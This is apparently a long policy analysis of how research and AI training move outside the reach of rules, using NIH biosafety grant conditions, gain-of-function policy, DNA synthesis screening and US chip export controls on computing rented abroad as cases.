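Lending moves easily because a company that loses its bank loan can borrow from a fund, which needs no special equipment to make the loan. Frontier training depends on scarce chips and staff, so the lending studies probably overstate how readily it would move. Stem cell research is a closer match for frontier training, because scientists had to build a second laboratory before they could do the work the rules still allowed. Lending may be the better comparison for a small team adapting an open-weight model on a few machines.

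Companies can relabel a product without any mobile inputs. Yew and colleagues treat Chrysler's case as a precedent for companies that keep their products out of the AI Act's stricter categories. They suggest that the AI counterpart to the folding seats could be a person who approves each output. The Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, so a company might add this step and then argue that its product falls outside the definition. People tend to defer to AI advice, so the approval step might do little for safety.

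The mortgage market has many lenders, and in the model by Buchak and colleagues, new ones can enter whenever they can make a profit. Frontier AI has few developers and is expensive to enter, which should keep leakage lower. But the stem cell recovery came largely from a small group of elite institutions and internationally connected scientists. If an exemption covers the most capable AI developers, leakage could still be high even though there are few of them.

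Banks paid limited attention to the leveraged-lending guidance until supervisors made clear what they wanted. A vaguely worded AI rule might likewise cause no migration in its first year or two and plenty once regulators begin to enforce it, so a lack of early migration would be weak evidence that an exemption is harmless. The slow pace of regulators is more worrying. They took about a decade to stop classifying vehicles like the PT Cruiser as trucks, whereas frontier AI developers replace their models within months. An AI study that needed eight years of data, as the mortgage study did, would be out of date by the time it was published.

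AI differs most from mortgage lending in how well risk can be measured. Americans take out millions of mortgages, and within two years it is clear which borrowers have fallen behind, so Buchak and colleagues could detect a gap of 0.02 percentage points. There is no such record for the catastrophes that people fear most from AI. Researchers can compare covered and exempt developers on safety tests or security practices, but these are only proxies for harm. Even in finance, default rates don't measure the danger that Kim and colleagues raise, which comes from banks lending to the non-banks that replaced them. A regulated AI company that supplied computing power or models to exempt developers would create a similar connection, and comparing the two groups' safety records wouldn't measure that danger either.

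## Biosafety rules that bound only publicly funded laboratories

Most American rules on hazardous biological research are conditions attached to grants. A scientist who accepts federal money agrees to take certain precautions, and the funding agency can withdraw the money if she does not. An agency can set these terms without waiting for Congress, but it cannot impose them on people who never seek its funding. The limit on federal funding for stem cell research worked the same way.

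Private laboratories are free from these rules mostly because of a scope limit, since the funding agencies never had authority over them. But grant conditions can also cover work that the grants don't fund. The current NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA cover all such work at any institution that takes NIH money for some of it. A scientist at such a university therefore can't avoid them by having a private foundation fund one experiment. She would have to move to an employer that takes no NIH money for this kind of research, which is a much bigger step.

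### The race to make insulin

Recombinant DNA work joins DNA from different sources and copies it inside living cells, often bacteria. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* reports that scientists in the field led the discussion of its safety, although the risks remained hypothetical. The first NIH guidelines, issued in June 1976, matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, from P1, roughly an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed facility suitable for the deadliest pathogens.

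Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy noticed the gap within weeks. In July 1976 they urged President Gerald Ford to explore every way of getting all sectors to follow the guidelines. Congress considered several bills to do this over the next two years but passed none.

Drug companies had good reason to want the new technique. Insulin came from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, and Irving Johnson of Eli Lilly recalled worrying about a shortage from the early 1970s. Teams at Harvard, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and a new company called Genentech set out to make human insulin in bacteria. The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) reported that the winner could expect lucrative contracts and probably a Nobel Prize. Critics were already asking whether some researchers had taken shortcuts.

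The UCSF team broke the rules early in 1977, apparently by mistake. Axel Ullrich and his colleagues had copied the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that NIH had provisionally approved but not yet certified. They discovered the error on 1 March, destroyed what they had made and repeated the work with a certified carrier. By May they could announce success. NIH certified the original carrier that July, according to an oral history recorded by Sally Smith Hughes. The guidelines clearly caused the loss of the first batch, but they delayed the team by only a few months and drove nobody into research the rules didn't cover. They probably added little safety here, since NIH certified the same carrier soon afterwards.

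The guidelines required P4 containment for copying the human gene from human tissue, and Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had no P4 laboratory available at home. In September 1978 its members flew to England to use one at Porton Down, a British government site for research on dangerous microbes. The attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated their samples. The guidelines caused this relocation, but the scientists went abroad to comply with them and worked under stricter containment than they had at Harvard.

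In August 1978, scientists at Genentech and City of Hope, a research hospital near Los Angeles, became the first to produce human insulin in bacteria. They built the gene chemically instead of copying it from human tissue. The NIH guidelines reserved their strictest containment levels for DNA from the cells of humans and other mammals, so the synthetic route needed no P4 laboratory. The guidelines also did not bind Genentech, because it took no NIH grants, though it said it followed them voluntarily.

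Genentech's chemistry explains more of its success than its private funding does, because a grantee could also have used synthetic DNA. Genentech had other reasons to choose that chemistry. Its partners at City of Hope specialised in building DNA, and they had already applied to NIH for money to make a different hormone in the same way. Genentech paid for that project because NIH refused to. The guidelines slowed Genentech's rivals and so probably widened its lead, which means an exempt actor grew while covered ones held back. The guidelines were not the reason for the company's founding or, as far as the record shows, for its choice of method.

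There is also little sign that the shift raised total risk. Biologists worried that DNA from human tissue might carry unknown and harmful sequences along with the desired gene. A synthetic gene contained only what the chemists had put into it, so the less regulated method was arguably safer.

The difference in treatment soon shrank. *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, by Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, describes how a long struggle to revise the guidelines ended in December 1978. The revision lowered containment levels for most experiments. Industry faced a new difficulty as it scaled up because, as Johnson notes, Lilly had begun work on its insulin before any federal guidelines existed for large-scale or commercial production. From 1980 NIH let companies register their projects voluntarily, and Lilly and others did so. They had an obvious motive,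 since they still needed Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval to sell the insulin and did not want Congress to revive the bills.

A clearer case of avoidance came in 1980, when Martin Cline, an NIH grantee at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into patients with an inherited blood disorder in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. NIH penalised him, and he lost grants. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes this case and several others, including recombinant experiments at Harvard that went ahead without the required agreement with NIH. A funder can punish a scientist for work done abroad as long as he wants its money again. The Harvard case shows that laboratories covered by the rules also break them, so their work is not automatically safer.

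### A city that covered every laboratory

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and asked a panel of residents to study the matter. In February 1977 it lifted the moratorium and passed an ordinance that required every laboratory in the city, including privately funded ones, to follow the NIH guidelines. Several other local governments also passed ordinances.

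A company that wanted to avoid the guidelines now had a reason to stay out of Cambridge, but Biogen, which Gilbert had helped found in 1978, chose to open a laboratory there. In 1981 the council amended the ordinance to deal with commercial work, adding a permit system. Biogen moved in the next year. Many others followed, and Cambridge became one of the densest clusters of biotechnology companies in the world.

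Cambridge's rules, which had no exemption for private companies, evidently did not drive the industry away. Some in the industry have argued that the rules helped, because a company with a permit knew what was required of it and had less to fear from its neighbours. That is hard to test, because biotechnology companies wanted to be near Harvard and MIT and might have come in even larger numbers without an ordinance. A firm could also comply cheaply by then, because NIH had relaxed the guidelines that the city was enforcing. Cambridge shows that a rule covering private companies can be compatible with growth when the rule is light and the location is valuable. A large market can similarly keep developers who would rather not comply.

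### The 2014 pause and the reviews that followed

The modern dispute concerns gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more harmful or more transmissible. Supporters say it helps them design vaccines and anticipate how diseases will evolve. Critics fear an altered pathogen could escape or someone could misuse the results. Successive administrations have tightened the rules, but almost always through funding.

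| Measure | Federally funded work | Work without federal money |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | No new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Laboratories invited to pause voluntarily |
| 2017 framework | Extra review before the health department funds certain projects | Not covered |
| 2024 policy | One system for pandemic pathogens and other research open to misuse | Not covered at institutions without federal funding |
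| July 2026 policy | Ban on funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" | Yearly reports from institutions that also take federal life-sciences money; encouragement for the rest |
| November 2026 screening policy | Synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers | Not covered |

The pause began in October 2014. When it ended three years later, NIH's director, Francis Collins, said it had stopped 21 projects, ten of which NIH then allowed to resume as exceptions. Five of the ten were on influenza and five were on MERS, a coronavirus disease that had recently emerged in the Middle East. Agencies could grant an exception if they judged the research urgently necessary for public health or national security. Nearly half of the stopped projects therefore restarted with federal money and the government's knowledge.

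Eleven projects remained, and what happened to them matters to anyone worried about migration. Their scientists could have sought private money, moved abroad, changed the experiments or worked on something else. Nobody seems to have traced them one by one, and eleven is too few for a statistical comparison like the one Furman and colleagues made in stem cell research.

In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced the pause with a review system. Funding agencies would refer proposals expected to create, transfer or use "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" to a panel drawn from across the department. The framework did not treat a pathogen as enhanced if it arose from developing vaccines or from surveillance, the monitoring of pathogens in circulation. These were explicit exemptions, whereas private laboratories were outside the framework's scope to begin with.

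By early 2023 the department had reviewed only three projects. Scientists may have proposed few such experiments after years of controversy, the definition may have been too narrow to cover many, or agency staff may have failed to refer projects that met it. A scientist could also have described a risky project as vaccine work, but the low count does not show that anyone did.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on such research, reviewed the system that winter. It found the definition too narrow and recommended removing the blanket exclusions for vaccine work and surveillance. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the department had given agencies no standard for deciding when they should "reasonably anticipate" an enhanced pathogen. Both findings support the explanation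 that the system missed projects, though neither body established how many.

In the same month, the department's inspector general published an audit of three NIH awards, worth about $8 million in total, to the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance. EcoHealth had passed about $1.8 million of this to eight other organisations, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The auditors found that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively. They also found that EcoHealth had submitted one progress report nearly two years late and could not obtain scientific records from the Wuhan institute. The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed, but the findings on supervision do not depend on it.

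The grant conditions applied on paper to those foreign partners, with no exemption, but the funder depended on an intermediary to enforce them. Extending a rule to more actors adds little when nobody can check the activity it covers. A regulator who extended AI rules to overseas subcontractors could face the same problem.

The line between publicly and privately funded research can be unclear. In 2022, NIH looked into whether a Boston University experiment on the virus that causes COVID-19 should have gone through federal review. The university replied that it had no duty to disclose the experiment because it had used its own money, although its scientists had used tools developed with NIH grants. The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had both approved the work. Nothing in the public record suggests that the scientists chose university money to avoid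 federal review. Still, the case shows that a university could at least argue that paying for an experiment itself exempted the work from federal review, and that a local rule could apply where a federal one might not.

### The promise to cover private research

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, which was due to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it did, President Donald Trump signed an order to replace it. To meet the order's immediate demands, NIH told institutions on 18 June to search their portfolios for dangerous gain-of-function research by the end of the month (Elliott, 2025). According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy that followed, 40 projects were paused in 2025. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, and they were still on hold in September 2026.

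Section 5 of the White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* also addressed dangerous gain-of-function research conducted without federal funding. It gave the president's science office 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop and implement a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" this research. Previous policies had not covered it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

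*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, more than eight months after that date, reduced the promise to a footnote. It acknowledges that stopping such work at all American organisations would take a new statute, and it leaves further measures, including any for privately funded research, to a working group that will "explore" them. This is probably right as a matter of law, since a president can set conditions on federal grants but needs authority from Congress to forbid a company from doing research with its own money.

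The July policy nevertheless extends the conditions on federal funding about as far as they can go. An institution that takes any federal money for life sciences must check all its work in the field against the new definitions. Every year, it must also report relevant research with other funding to its main federal funder. Companies count as institutions, so the policy also covers a vaccine maker with a federal research contract. An institution that violates the policy can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Laboratories with no federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent procedures, and those that don't may find it harder to get federal money later.

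The move from review to prohibition gives scientists determined to continue this research more reason to seek private sponsors. Under the old policy, a grantee could wait for the panel's answer or avoid the review by finding private money. Under the new one, she cannot get federal funding for work that meets the definition. Her university may still host the work with private funding if it reports it, since the policy only encourages institutions to stop such research.

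A researcher whose project is paused may not find a private funder. Companies pay for research that could lead to a product, and much gain-of-function work produces knowledge that nobody can sell. Tuberculosis mostly affects poor countries, so a drug company is unlikely to fund the paused projects, though a charitable foundation might. Many of the projects will probably stop, which would mean a low leakage rate but also, if the critics are right about the projects' value, a loss of useful research. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told Huxiu's source that the policy could be too loose or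 too strict.

The July policy also exempts purely computational research from its prohibition, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The policy applies again once a proposal includes making the agent. The White House has assigned a group to monitor the overlap between biology and AI. The exemption probably does little harm while turning a design into an organism remains difficult and supervised, but it leaves much of the burden on DNA suppliers.

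NIH is rewriting its recombinant DNA guidelines. The draft it published in August 2026 would extend them to all biohazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk work. NIH acknowledges that modern science crosses sectors and borders, but it can still impose the new rules only as a condition of its own funding.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen, and they began doing so though no law required it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history with the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private bodies developed screening software for voluntary use. The government later made using suppliers that screen a condition of life-sciences funding, in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid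 Synthesis Screening*. The May 2025 order directed that the framework be revised.

The replacement for the 2024 framework was released on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, and will apply in full from October 2027. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that print it only from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, whereas the 2024 framework relied on suppliers' own assurances. Suppliers must also verify their customers and report suspicious orders.

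This rule differs from the others because it applies to purchases. A supplier with both public and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, so screening could extend to private customers the rule does not cover. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes for this outcome, according to Wang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026). In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), Hopkins suggests that foreign suppliers may also adopt American standards to keep access to American buyers.

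The policy could also discourage some suppliers from screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost, and that the policy's preamble describes responsible firms having to compete with those that skip safeguards. If screening makes DNA slower or more expensive to buy, suppliers that don't screen could specialise in customers who don't need federal money. The buyers that screening is meant to catch would then be concentrated among those suppliers. This is a prediction, though, and the large American suppliers already screen voluntarily. They have endorsed a law for the whole market, which would remove competition from cheaper suppliers that don't screen.

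The policy also exempts the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, since it covers only newly sold ones, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Wang's source. Manufacturers may offer to exchange old machines or buy them back but don't have to. This gap should narrow as the old machines wear out, unless they become valuable because nobody checks what they make.

Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to private buyers. The House bill, introduced on 31 August, had reached only the committee stage, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative now hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

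### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022, a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse led officials in Reedley, California, to an illegal private laboratory. They found thousands of vials of biological material, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) listed at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and tuberculosis, and one freezer was labeled "Ebola".

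Members of Congress have treated Reedley as proof that private laboratories need federal oversight. In *Select Committee In-Depth Video Outlining Investigation into Biolab in Reedley, California*, a House committee asked why the law let a laboratory like this one buy deadly pathogens from American laboratories without scrutiny. A later bill, H.R. 5747, went to committee in October 2025 and was still there the next February, when its supporters wrote to House leaders. In their *Letter Calling for an Hearing on H.R.5747* (2026), they complained of "a real oversight gray zone".

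In May 2026 a jury convicted the laboratory's operator, Jia Bei Zhu, on 12 counts, all concerning his sale of more than a million faulty COVID-19 tests and his lies to the FDA. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, in *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, federal agencies traced the pathogens to a failed attempt to make tests and concluded that the pathogens had posed no risk to humans. The House committee had earlier accused the CDC of pressing for the pathogens to be destroyed without testing. If that is true, nobody can now fully check the agencies' conclusion. Zhu has asked for a new trial, and the court has set his sentencing for 14 December, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

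In *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026), Reedley's city manager told ABC30 she was surprised that none of the charges related to the biological material. That is the best evidence for the gap. A private company could keep a collection of pathogens in a warehouse, and prosecutors charged its operator, Zhu, with fraud. But Zhu had not left a funded laboratory to escape a grant condition, and selling fake tests is not the kind of research such conditions target. The case shows how little the government may know about private laboratories, but not that biosafety rules push research into them.

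### Nobody counts private research

GAO reported in 2009 that no federal agency was responsible for tracking the number of high-containment laboratories in the country or their combined risk. Years later, witnesses were still describing disjointed oversight to Congress, and the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* called for better standards across the public and private sectors. The Federal Select Agent Program serves as a partial register because it licenses anyone, including companies, who holds listed pathogens and toxins. It can count the private laboratories that hold those agents, but not experiments on other agents.

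The claim that funding rules have caused private research to grow cannot be tested without a count of that research. Scientific papers usually name their funders, so a researcher could look for a rise in privately funded pathogen papers after 2014. But companies publish only some of their work, and a scientist who had moved to avoid scrutiny would be among the least likely to publish. The yearly reports required by the July 2026 policy could eventually help, but they start at the same time as the ban, so there will be no earlier figures for comparison. Funders will also treat the reports as proprietary where appropriate, and laboratories with no federal money will not file any.

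Defenders of the present arrangement reply that private laboratories still face other legal and financial constraints. The select agent rules and workplace safety law apply regardless of who funds the work, as do local ordinances in some cities, such as Cambridge. The FDA inspects companies that want to sell a medical product. People harmed by an accident can sue, and an insurer may demand precautions before covering a laboratory. A company also risks its reputation and its investors' money, and may lose more from a leak than a university would.

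Private laboratories are not entirely unsupervised, because liability and insurance put some pressure on them to be careful. That pressure works best for ordinary accidents, such as an infected technician, where the victim can identify the cause and the company can pay, but it works badly for an epidemic. Suppose a company worth $50 million runs a laboratory that could cause $10 billion of harm. A precaution that cut the probability of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10 million to society but only about $50,000 to the company, which can't lose more than it has. Insurance helps only up to the limit of the policy. The victims would also have to prove where the pathogen came from, which can remain in dispute for years.

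Private law did have some success against Zhu. One of his customers sued, and a court-ordered inspection in mid-2022 found refrigerators full of pathogens at his original site in Fresno, months before the city of Reedley noticed the hose. He responded by renaming the company and moving it to Reedley.

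## Chip export controls and computing rented abroad

Rented computing is the best-documented case of AI development moving to where a rule does not apply, because buying and renting advanced AI chips produces invoices, leases and loan records. Chinese companies trained models abroad on chips they could not buy at home. It is much harder to establish how much training they moved and what they would have done otherwise.

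### A rule about shipping

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for shipping the most powerful AI chips to China, and it seldom granted one. A year later it extended the requirement to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the first limits, and to shipments to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries.

Both rules controlled the movement of physical objects. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the remote-access gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The agency concluded that a company selling computing power over a network exports nothing. For example, a customer in Hangzhou can train a model on chips in Malaysia and download it.

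BIS warned in May 2025 that even a provider renting out computing might need a licence if it knew a Chinese customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Training ordinary commercial models did not trigger this requirement.

| How a Chinese company could use advanced American chips | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Import them into China | Licence required | Licence required |
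| Own them through a subsidiary abroad | Licence required, though in doubt for about a year from May 2025 | Licence required |
| Rent them in a third country | No licence | Licence required above a size limit |
| Rent or own them in the United States | No licence | No licence |
| Buy smuggled ones | Illegal | Illegal |

Renting chips abroad also works better than smuggling them. A renter can sign a contract for thousands of chips, and the chips' owner can borrow against that contract and call the manufacturer when something breaks. Buyers of smuggled chips pay extra and get no warranty. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that by early November 2026 a rack of B300s, among Nvidia's best chips, cost $2.8 million on the black market.

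Legal rentals of computing abroad can hide chip smuggling, because a data centre with Chinese tenants is a plausible destination for chips that are later sent on to China. Techzine's *Banned Nvidia chips shipped via Singapore to Chinese data center* (2026) describes chips that reached China through a cloud company and links the case to Megaspeed, the Singapore firm under investigation. Stopping these rentals may make smuggling harder to disguise, but it also gives Chinese companies more reason to smuggle.

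### The quotas nobody enforced

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the worldwide supply of chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. It would also have controlled the weights of some advanced closed models, but not open ones.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule exempted chips sent to 18 allies and partners, as well as small amounts sent to any country not under an arms embargo. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* gives the limit for small amounts as 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per customer per year.

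BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A customer could therefore have bought around 1,700 H100s a year under the small-order exception. Most countries outside the group of allies would have had a quota of 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 H100s, with separate allowances for approved data-centre companies.

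Chip makers opposed the rule. SIA (2025), the American semiconductor industry's trade association, called the approach "poorly calibrated" and complained that it covered mainstream products regardless of what buyers did with them or how many they bought. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

That announcement made it easier both to rent chips abroad and to ship them to Chinese companies' subsidiaries there. The quotas would have limited how many chips data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia had available to rent out, though renting would have remained legal. The announcement also left companies unsure which older requirements still applied, as Morrison Foerster notes, and some chips may have gone directly to the subsidiaries. About a year later, the Commerce Department said it would enforce licence requirements for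 those subsidiaries, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The department did not tell data centres to stop using the chips they already had.

In January 2026, the government loosened its policy on shipments to China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips, including the H200, an improved H100 with more memory. The conditions in the Federal Register capped total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. Chinese buyers also had to screen their own customers to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely, ten months before BIS acted against remote access in Malaysia.

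Licensed H200 sales should have made renting abroad a little less attractive. But the newer B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000, more than twice the H200's, so a company that wanted the best hardware still had to get it some other way.

### Training, leases and guesses

The strongest evidence is still the November 2025 newspaper report on Alibaba and ByteDance, because people with knowledge of the matter described the training itself. Most later reports concern leases, which show that a company had the use of some chips but not whether it trained models on them, ran finished models for customers, or left them idle.

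The smallest and best documented of the well-known leases gave INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, the use of roughly 2,300 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The Wall Street Journal traced the chips through each company that handled them. An American server maker, part-owned by a Chinese company, sold servers containing the chips to an Indonesian telecoms operator, which made them available to INF Tech, and nobody has shown that any of these steps broke the law.

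Tencent, which owns WeChat, reportedly made a $1.2 billion arrangement in Japan covering 15,000 B200 chips, or $80,000 a chip. ByteDance's deal in Malaysia was larger, at about 36,000 B200s according to the Journal, but those chips were only planned, so the deal is weaker evidence of computing that ByteDance actually used. The planned number is also more than the Diffusion Rule's quota would have let all of Malaysia import in three years, at least outside the allowances for approved companies.

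The performance of a strong Chinese model, such as Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is poor evidence of where it was trained. A model performs the same whether its developer rented chips abroad, smuggled them or bought them before the controls. Officials would need leases or computing logs to find out. By the end of August 2026, the US government was considering limits on remote use of chips anyway, according to *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026).

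### How much training moved

The three deals come to about 53,000 chips, and there are surely other leases that reporters have not found. Calculating a leakage rate also requires the number of chips that the controls kept out of China, which nobody knows. Assuming all 53,000 were used for displaced training, leakage would be about 5% if the controls kept out a million equivalent chips and 53% if they kept out 100,000.

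Offshore training reportedly rose after April 2025, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had made for China. A month later, the government decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. The first change reduced the supply of chips in China, and the second removed a limit on the supply abroad. Either may have contributed to the rise, but the timing alone cannot separate their effects.

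The H20 was also better at running models than at training them, so losing it should not by itself have stopped much training in China. Companies might still have trained abroad to free up older chips at home for running models for their users. The US government let H20 sales resume that summer, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chips, so the Chinese government caused some of the shortage that pushed companies abroad.

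The November 2025 report described DeepSeek as an exception that trained its models in China, having built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the controls. This suggests that the other companies trained abroad because they were short of chips. But DeepSeek also has no large overseas cloud business, so it had less reason to be in South-East Asia.

Alibaba and ByteDance would have needed some of those servers for foreign customers regardless of American policy, because nearby servers respond faster and some governments and companies want their data to stay in the region. The same chips can train a model at night and serve Indonesian customers during the day. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad, however, keep some work on Chinese customers' data in China.

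How much training "moved" also depends on the comparison. Without any chip controls, most of it would presumably have happened in China, so the controls relocated it. If the controls had covered rentals from the start, companies would have had to use Chinese chips, older Nvidia stock or smuggled goods, or train less. Only the second comparison measures how much training was possible because the controls didn't cover rentals, and before November 2026 there was almost no evidence to base it on.

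Smuggling may have supplied much more computing than the known leases did. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about 750,000 chips, 14 times the number in the three deals.

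Nanos and colleagues base part of their case on trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records where it sent them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. Recent shipments connected with Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which Nanos and colleagues consider too expensive for ordinary servers.

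They call this evidence infallible, which is too strong. They acknowledge that the customs category includes ordinary servers. The jump in price also came in 2026, after BIS had begun to consider licences for H200s, so an expensive server that arrived that year was not necessarily smuggled. Their private data may be better, but outsiders can't check it.

The rentals' effect on total risk depends on the danger in question. BIS is worried about foreign governments using models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rentals increased those risks by supplying computing that the controls were meant to deny. But the controls never required safety testing, so training a model in Malaysia instead of Hangzhou did not avoid any American safety inspection. The location therefore made little difference to the risk from accidents or from models that their developers cannot control,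 unless renting allowed companies to train larger models than they otherwise could.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its answer on 16 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it took effect three days later, before the public had finished commenting. The agency's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen that before.

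BIS now requires a supplier to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. This condition applies to the supply of the chips, and BIS did not declare that renting is an export. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips involved, and the limit is equivalent to about 333 B200s or 760 H100s. INF Tech's arrangement was about seven times the limit, Tencent's 45 times and ByteDance's 108 times.

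The condition applies to the chips themselves and, as Morrison Foerster explains, continues to apply after the first sale. An operator that imports chips to serve Malaysian banks and later rents them to ByteDance needs a licence at that point, even if it bought them from someone else. Data centres that already had customers like ByteDance may have no new shipment to license, but BIS has given them until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would mainly affect their next order of chips, so they are less of a threat to an operator that doesn't plan to buy from Nvidia again.

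The government reviews applications case by case, so it may allow some rentals to continue. Even that would be a considerable change, because the government would know who was renting.

The second part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even when no Chinese company will use them. Shipments to US-headquartered companies are exempt, subject to reporting requirements. BIS considers chips in these five countries more likely than usual to end up elsewhere, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Japan is not on the list, so Tencent's supplier there can still receive chips for Japanese customers without a licence, but the condition on serving Chinese companies applies to it just as it would in Malaysia.

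Congress has been working on a more direct approach. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the government control a foreigner's use of a chip over a network as it controls exports, so it would not need to wait for a shipment. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, noted that a Senate bill was still pending when BIS acted, and Nanos and colleagues expected more legislation in December.

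### Where the work could go next

The most obvious remaining route is to use chips in the United States. Selling a chip to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, so the new condition does not apply. As Nanos and colleagues note, Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. An American court could at least order such a data centre to hand over its records, which it could not easily do in Malaysia, but no one has to report the tenants routinely. It would also be strange for an export control to move Chinese training runs to the United States.

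Companies headquartered in the United States don't need a licence for shipments to the five countries if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company can equip its own data centre in Malaysia under this exemption, but it still needs a licence to rent more than 333 B200s to ByteDance. The exemption is likely to shift computing from Malaysian-owned data centres to American-owned ones, which the US government probably wants.

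A company could try to look American to qualify. The rule depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and suppliers must investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership. The worry is plausible, since INF Tech's chips passed through an American firm with a Chinese shareholder. But disguising an ultimate parent is probably harder than redescribing a workload.

That makes the exemption for commercial recommender systems more troubling. ByteDance built its business on recommending videos, so it can plausibly claim to need enormous computing power for recommendations, and the same chips can train language models. Suppose the company rented 10,000 B200s for recommendations and secretly used a fifth of them to train a language model. Those 2,000 chips would have a TPP of 72 million, six times the limit. To detect this, the cloud provider would have to notice a change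 in the workload, even though it has promised its customers privacy.

A developer could also stay below the limit. Running at 40% of their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 333 B200s would take about six months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which is slow by the standards of the largest developers but still of some use. Splitting a bigger run among several small data centres is less promising, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange data and the rule counts linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers. That separation would suit many small, independent jobs better than one large one.

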